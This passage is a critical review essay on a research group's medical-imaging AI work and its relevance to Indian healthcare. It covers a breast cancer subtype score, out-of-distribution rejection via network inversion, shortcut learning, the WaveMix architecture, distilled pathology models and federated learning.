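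The main table of hazard ratios lists no adjustment for age, tumour size or stage. In the 2023 study, adjusting for these reduced the excess risk by about a third, and a similar reduction here would leave the overall result well short of significance. The difference in overall survival was larger, at 79.1% against 46.6% after ten years, but age may explain part of it, since the lowest-scoring quarter of patients were almost four years older on average than the highest-scoring quarter. In the admixed group, overall survival was lower than progression-free survival, presumably because the progression measure leaves out some deaths from other causes.

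The binary score also treats every kind of admixture alike, which is a weakness because the 2023 results suggest that admixture with basal cancer may be less harmful than admixture with HER2. The team had too few cases to train a network that could distinguish between the kinds.

All the cases came from TCGA, and only 17 of the 230 test cases came from hospitals that had supplied no training cases. Kurian and colleagues say it is important to replicate the work in other collections. They also report that the score behaved similarly in those 17 cases, which came from eight hospitals, and take this as evidence that the network had not simply learned to recognise hospitals. This is a reasonable response to a concern that Murchan and colleagues also raise.

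Seventeen cases are too few to be conclusive, however. TCGA also sent tissue to specialised centres for slide preparation and scanning, so even these cases didn't test the network on slides that a hospital had stained and scanned itself. The team considers this standardisation a strength in a proof of concept because it removes unwanted variation, but it also means that the study provides little evidence about domain shift.

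### What happens on other collections

No other group appears to have published a replication. Newer studies have tested related networks on outside slides, but mostly to identify a tumour's subtype rather than to measure the mixture within luminal A.

In *Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Model for Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, Kiraz, Fernandez-Martin and colleagues (2025) used slides from 538 patients at a Norwegian hospital. The network separated triple-negative cancers, which lack three proteins that guide treatment, from the rest with an accuracy of 83%. Calling every tumour "not triple-negative" would have scored 76%. With four subtypes, accuracy fell to 64%, while calling every tumour luminal A would have scored 53%. The team had retrained the network's final layer on local slides, so a network used without local retraining might do worse.

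Borji, Kronreif and colleagues (2026) trained the model in *A deep learning pipeline for PAM50 subtype classification using histopathology images* on TCGA and tested it on 122 slides from CPTAC, a separate US collection. Its F-score fell from 0.90 on TCGA to 0.80 on CPTAC, which is still a good result. They cite the luminal A study but don't repeat it.

*Domain generalisation challenges in breast cancer molecular classification using foundation models* (Fernandez-Romero, Ramos-Berciano and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for the same move from TCGA to CPTAC. It compares 13 image-reading networks, most pretrained on huge collections of pathology slides. Even the best one lost a lot of accuracy on CPTAC, especially for HER2-enriched tumours. Differences in staining and in how the network represented the images together accounted for 80% of the variation in these losses, but that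 analysis covered only 11 categories.

The large difference between the two studies is hard to explain. Borji and colleagues describe the CPTAC slides as wax-embedded tissue, while Fernandez-Romero and colleagues describe them as frozen and trained only on frozen TCGA slides to match. Frozen sections preserve cell structure less well, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

Given these results, the luminal A score would probably also lose accuracy on slides from elsewhere. Separating luminal A from luminal B is a particular concern because the two are hard to tell apart on H and E slides, and luminal B was the most common alternative in the 2019 study. Kiraz and colleagues suggest that counting dividing cells automatically would help, since luminal B tumours usually grow faster.

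Another group could start checking the score with fairly little work, because Kurian and colleagues have released their code and Borji and colleagues found 51 luminal A slides in CPTAC. If the score's true correlation with the gene measure were still 0.52, a sample of that size would usually give a correlation between about 0.3 and 0.7, which is enough to tell whether the score works at all outside TCGA. Testing the survival claim would require hundreds of patients with at least ten years of follow-up.

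## What does he think medical AI in India needs, and does his research supply it?

Sethi thinks India should use AI to ease its shortage of specialists, with small models, open Indian data and doctors in charge. He and his collaborator Swapnil Rane, of Tata Memorial Centre, argued for this in a November 2025 opinion article in The Week, *Why AI alone won’t heal Indian’s healthcare*. Sethi's group has worked on much of what they recommend, but it has tested most of the relevant methods on small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, and only rarely on medical images.

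### The case for a public mission

Sethi and Rane write that India has barely a fifth of the radiologists and pathologists it needs, and that doctors catch only about a fifth of cancers early. Patients pay for more than 65% of health care themselves. Only about a third of patients whose cancers might respond to a targeted drug, such as trastuzumab for HER2-positive breast cancer, get the necessary test. Sethi and Rane want AI to help by flagging anomalies in scans for a doctor to review, transcribing notes and predicting what a hospital will need.

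They don't trust the market to do it, because they think profit motives lead to unnecessary procedures and ruinous medical debt, as in the United States. They want the government to pick specific problems, including tuberculosis, sickle-cell anaemia, diabetes and the most common cancers, and lead a national effort on them, as it did with polio. They want each model to be small and solve one real problem. They cite India's space agency, ISRO, which they say succeeded by using resources efficiently, not by being the biggest.

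The models would need data from many kinds of hospitals and patients. Tata Memorial has a Cancer Image Biobank, but Sethi and Rane want collections that reach well beyond major hospitals, with anonymised records in a standard format and strict oversight of access. They consider privacy essential but warn that too much fear of sharing data can paralyse research.

Another Indian project, *Predicting EGFR Mutation in LUAD from Histopathological Whole-Slide Images* (2025), used 200 Indian slides of lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, to predict a mutation that guides treatment. Two public bodies, the Indian Council of Medical Research and the Department of Biotechnology, helped fund it, but institutional policy forbids sharing the slides. If the government wants open data, it could start by requiring the researchers it funds to share their data.

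Sethi and Rane also want AI centres inside hospitals, led jointly by doctors and engineers. Senior doctors would get time off from routine work, and engineers would get competitive pay. Doctors would stay in control. The software would be designed to show the reasons for its answers and how uncertain they are, and to handle poor data cautiously, just as a junior doctor knows when to defer to a senior one.

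Most of this seems sensible, but the article gives no costs and no sources for its figures. It also presents its authors' own institutions as models. Rane heads the Tata Memorial department they praise, and IIT Bombay hosts one of the research centres. Cheaper testing would do little for patients who can't afford the drug afterwards, which may be one reason so few of them get tested.

### Teaching a classifier to reject junk

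An ordinary classifier divides all its probability among the classes it was trained on, with none left for inputs that fit no class. A network trained on handwritten digits will therefore label a picture of a shoe as a digit, often with high confidence.

Pirzada Suhail, a researcher in Sethi's department, has led the group's work on this problem. The work relies on network inversion, which means generating inputs that a trained classifier assigns to a given class. In *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024) froze a trained classifier and trained a second network, the generator, to turn random numbers into images. They ran each image through the classifier and adjusted the generator until the classifier gave the intended class more than 95% of the time.

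A generator can meet this goal by producing the same successful image again and again. To get more variety, the team hid the intended class in a list of random numbers, where the position of the largest number gives the class. They also trained the generator to minimise four penalties at once:

L = α·L(KL) + β·L(CE) + γ·L(cosine) + δ·L(ortho)

L(CE) penalises images the classifier puts in the wrong class. L(KL) penalises any gap between the probabilities the team specified and those the classifier returned. The last two terms penalise images whose internal features are too similar. The Greek letters are the weights on the penalties. The classifier classified the resulting images with high confidence, although they were unlike anything in its training data.

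Such images are useful as examples of what to reject. In *Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Suhail, Shaik and Sethi (2025) added a "garbage" class to the classifier and filled it with random noise. After each round of training, they inverted the classifier to generate images it still wrongly accepted, moved them into the garbage class and trained the classifier again to reject them.

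After enough rounds, the generated images start to look like real ones, and moving those into the garbage class could make the classifier reject good images. A later version, which Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025), in *TIE*, describe, moves only images with high uncertainty. If a classifier has m classes, including garbage, and gives them probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the group's formula simplifies to

U = (1 − Σpᵢ²) × m/(m − 1).

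U is 0 when one class gets all the probability and 1 when all classes get equal shares. With three classes, it is about 0.06 when the probabilities are 98%, 1% and 1%, and 0.51 when they are 80%, 10% and 10%. A generated image goes into the garbage class if its U exceeds the average for the training images by more than half a standard deviation. The cut-off therefore falls as the classifier's predictions on real data become more confident.

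### How well the rejection worked

In the first 2025 paper, classifiers trained on one of four image sets assigned 77% to 90% of the images from the other three to the garbage class. With the later version and six sets, the range was 80% to 99%. When the garbage class held only noise, the range was 23% to 47%, so the inversion loop makes a large difference. The loop didn't reduce accuracy on familiar images.

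The near-perfect detection reported in the abstract of *TIE* applies to classifiers trained on the two easiest sets, handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes. For harder sets, the team needed a second check to catch foreign images that the classifier had not put in the garbage class. They tried four ways of scoring how unusual an image was, each with a cut-off that accepted 95% of legitimate images.

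The classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, sent 81% of the images from another photograph collection, TinyImageNet, to the garbage class. The best of the four scores accepted two-thirds of the rest, so about 12% of the TinyImageNet images got past both checks. The best score also differed between pairs of datasets. One that was almost perfect for digits accepted about 95% of the remaining TinyImageNet images. A hospital that doesn't know what kind of unusual images it will receive therefore can't choose the best score in advance.

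These figures also weaken an earlier finding. In the first 2025 paper, Suhail and colleagues reported that even the least confident answer on an image from the correct domain was more confident than the most confident mistake on a foreign image, so a single cut-off could separate the two. In later tests on the same kinds of data, the scores overlapped heavily, although the team now dropped the garbage output before computing them.

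None of the six sets is medical. Telling a digit from a shoe is also much easier than the task Sethi and Rane describe, because a blurred slide, or one with an unfamiliar stain, still looks like tissue. The junk images that inversion produces may not resemble such slides. The group's HistoROI filter, which discards blurred and folded regions, is closer to what a pathology department needs. Suhail and colleagues cite BAY-MED (2025), a method by Bala, Chauhan and Sethi for estimating uncertainty in breast cancer classification. They report that it made the classifier more robust to out-of-distribution images.

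### Shortcuts in the training images

A classifier can also be wrong about a familiar kind of image if it has learned the wrong cue, such as pen marks on cancer slides.

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) tested which networks do this most. They added a white four-by-four-pixel square to each training image, in a position that depended on the class. The trained networks were nearly perfectly accurate on images with the squares and much less accurate on clean images, so they had relied heavily on the squares' position.

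Vision transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another, were affected most, followed by plain fully connected networks. Convolutional networks, which build up from small local patterns, were affected least. Longer training and a high learning rate, which means larger adjustments at each step, both made the problem worse.

This experiment used digits, clothes, house numbers and tiny photographs, and its cue predicted the class every time. Real cues in pathology are less reliable and harder to spot. The experiment also used small networks, so it doesn't show that the large pretrained transformers now common in pathology are equally vulnerable. Suhail and Sethi say they want to study larger networks and natural shortcuts next.

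They used inversion here too, to reconstruct images from what each network had learned. Traces of the planted squares dominated the transformers' reconstructions. Inversion partly meets Sethi and Rane's demand for explainable systems, but it helps an engineer audit a model more than it helps a doctor understand one patient's result. The patch-by-patch colour map in the luminal A study is more useful to the doctor.

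### WaveMix and the case for small models

The group had been working on resource-efficient models for years before the article appeared. Jeevan, Viswanathan and colleagues (2022) designed *WaveMix*, an image-analysis network that needs less memory and computation, and they say their own limited computing resources inspired it.

Image networks store what they find in feature maps, grids of numbers that record where a pattern occurs. Most networks shrink these maps as they go. A common method, max pooling, keeps the largest number in every two-by-two square and discards the other three. WaveMix uses a wavelet transform instead. For a square with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the simplest version, the Haar transform, computes

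(a + b + c + d)/2, (a − b + c − d)/2, (a + b − c − d)/2 and (a − b − c + d)/2.

The first number is a coarse summary, and the others measure how the square changes from left to right, from top to bottom and diagonally. If the square holds 10, 8, 6 and 4, the results are 14, 2, 4 and 0. Half their sum gives back the 10, and similar sums recover the rest. Applying the transform to every square splits a 64 by 64 map into four 32 by 32 maps. This keeps the total at 4,096 numbers and loses no information.

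The transform's weights are fixed and need no training. Repeating it on the coarse map gives 16 by 16 and then 8 by 8 maps, which lets one block of the network combine information from distant parts of an image. Trained layers before the transform determine its input, and layers after it mix the results and restore the original size. When the team replaced the transform with max pooling, accuracy fell by 5% and memory use rose by 8%.

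Jeevan and colleagues compared WaveMix with other networks on ImageNet-1K, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained every network from scratch on a single graphics processor:

| Network | Learned parameters (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-large 0.75 | 4.0 | 69.8% |
| WaveMix-Lite | 13.5 | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 | 72.3% |
| ConvMixer | 24.4 | 74.6% |
| WaveMix | 28.9 | 75.3% |
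| Vision transformer (base) | 86.6 | 66.9% |

WaveMix was the most accurate, but it was larger than the two models closest to it in accuracy. MobileNet, which was designed for phones, came within about a point of WaveMix-Lite with less than a third of the parameters. The transformer was at a disadvantage because transformers usually need pretraining on very large datasets.

The results were more impressive on other tasks. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which a network has to label every pixel, WaveMix scored 82.7% with 63 million parameters, while the previous best network scored 82.4% with 85 million. WaveMix also processed seven images a second, compared with three for the other network, though that network's speed may have been measured on different hardware. On a set of galaxy images, WaveMix scored 95.4%, compared with 94.9% for a network almost ten times its size. The group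 has since adapted the design to fill in missing parts of pictures, in *WavePaint* (2023), and to sharpen low-resolution ones, in *WaveMixSR-V2* (2024).

### WaveMix on breast tissue

The group also tested WaveMix on breast tumour images in *Magnification Invariant Medical Image Analysis* (Jeevan, Kurian and Sethi, 2023). They used BreakHis, a collection of 7,909 images of benign and malignant tumours at four magnifications. They trained each network at one magnification and tested it at all four. WaveMix's accuracy never fell below 87%, while ConvMixer's fell as low as 81% and ResNet-34's to 78%. When training and test magnifications matched, ConvMixer was slightly more accurate than WaveMix.

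These scores may be inflated, because the team describes splitting the images 7:1:2 at each magnification but doesn't say whether it kept each patient's images in one set. All the images come from just 82 patients, and if one patient's images were in both the training and test sets, the networks could have scored well partly by recognising that patient's tissue. The transformers also received smaller versions of the images than WaveMix did, so they had less detail to work with. A magnification mismatch is often easy to correct, because scanners normally record the magnification and software can resize the image. Colour differences between laboratories are harder to fix, and this study didn't test them separately.

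### Large models that shrink

Since WaveMix appeared, many researchers have turned to foundation models, which are large networks, pretrained on huge collections of slides, that others can adapt to particular tasks. Researchers can now use large models to produce small ones, so this trend is less opposed to what Sethi and Rane recommend than it looks.

In *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash*, Usuyama, Valanarasu and colleagues (2026) describe a compressed version of GigaPath, a pathology model that processes image patches with a billion-parameter network. They trained a network of 22 million parameters to reproduce the large one's output, a process called distillation, and added a second small network that combines the patches of a slide. The small model averaged 0.826 on grading prostate biopsies and classifying brain tumours, compared with 0.853 for the original. It needed about 290 trillion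 operations for a large slide instead of 14,367 trillion.

This should help a hospital with little computing power, and the licence lets anyone use and adapt the model. The evidence so far comes from only two benchmarks, with one run on each, and Usuyama and colleagues say that hospitals shouldn't deploy the model without much broader testing.

It only partly supports the case for small models, though. Two other compact models that need the same computing power to run averaged only about 0.74 and 0.73, so small size isn't enough. Much of GigaPath-Flash's ability probably comes from the expensive billion-parameter model that had to be built first, and from the large collection of slides from the US health system Providence that the team used for pretraining.

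Sethi and Rane are probably right that India needn't build a giant model of its own for prestige. But for most pathology tasks, adapting an open, compressed model to Indian slides is now likely to be cheaper and more accurate than training a small one from scratch. Sethi's group already adapts existing models at times, and its luminal A network started from KimiaNet. No published test compares WaveMix with GigaPath-Flash on the same slides, so a specialised design might still perform better on some tasks. Either approach needs Indian slides for training and testing, because even large pretrained networks lost accuracy when researchers moved them between two US collections.

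### Training without pooling the data

Hospitals that can't release their slides might still train a model together through federated learning. A central server sends every hospital the same model. Each hospital trains it on its own data, keeps the images on site, and returns only the updated parameters. The server averages these and sends out the result for another round.

This works less well when hospitals differ. If one treats mostly cancer patients, its copy of the model may predict cancer too often, and averaging many such copies can produce a poor model. In *UniVarFL*, Gupta, Jangid and Sethi (2025) added two penalties to each site's training. One discourages bias against classes that are rare at that site, and the other spreads out the model's internal representations of images so that they don't cluster around features peculiar to that site.

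On HAM10000, a set of skin images, the method was 74.6% accurate, compared with 73.5% for the best competing method and 72.8% for plain averaging. The gain was larger on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs, when the team made the sites very unequal (56.9% against 51.7%). But on another photograph set, with milder differences between sites, the method scored 59.9%, well below the 69.1% for plain averaging. Gupta and colleagues don't discuss that shortfall, and anyone planning to use the method would need to know what caused it.

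The group's other paper, *FedAlign* (Gupta, Sutar and colleagues, 2025), deals with sites that took no part in training, such as a new hospital. The method mixes the "style" of different images, meaning the average level and spread of their features, and trains the model to give the same answer regardless of style. Stain colour is a kind of style, so the method could suit pathology well, but the group tested it only on everyday image sets. On one that includes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, its average accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 79.9% for the best rival, but on another set it was slightly less accurate than plain averaging.

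Both papers simulated the sites instead of connecting real hospitals. In a real network, every site would need scanners, labelled slides and computing power, which the smaller hospitals that Sethi and Rane want to include may not have. Contributing to an open dataset is probably easier for them. The group's oral cytology dataset, with samples from ten hospitals, answers the article's call for Indian data more directly than either method does.

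Federated learning doesn't guarantee privacy either. In the group's 2024 work on inversion, Suhail and colleagues used a classifier's parameters, along with general assumptions about what the images should look like, to reconstruct images resembling its training data. Federated sites send the same kind of parameters to the server. The reconstructions were better when the training set was smaller, so a hospital with few patients might reveal the most about them. The experiment used tiny images and simple networks, and the technique may not work as well on tissue images. Hospitals would still need to test for such leaks before relying on federated learning to protect patients.
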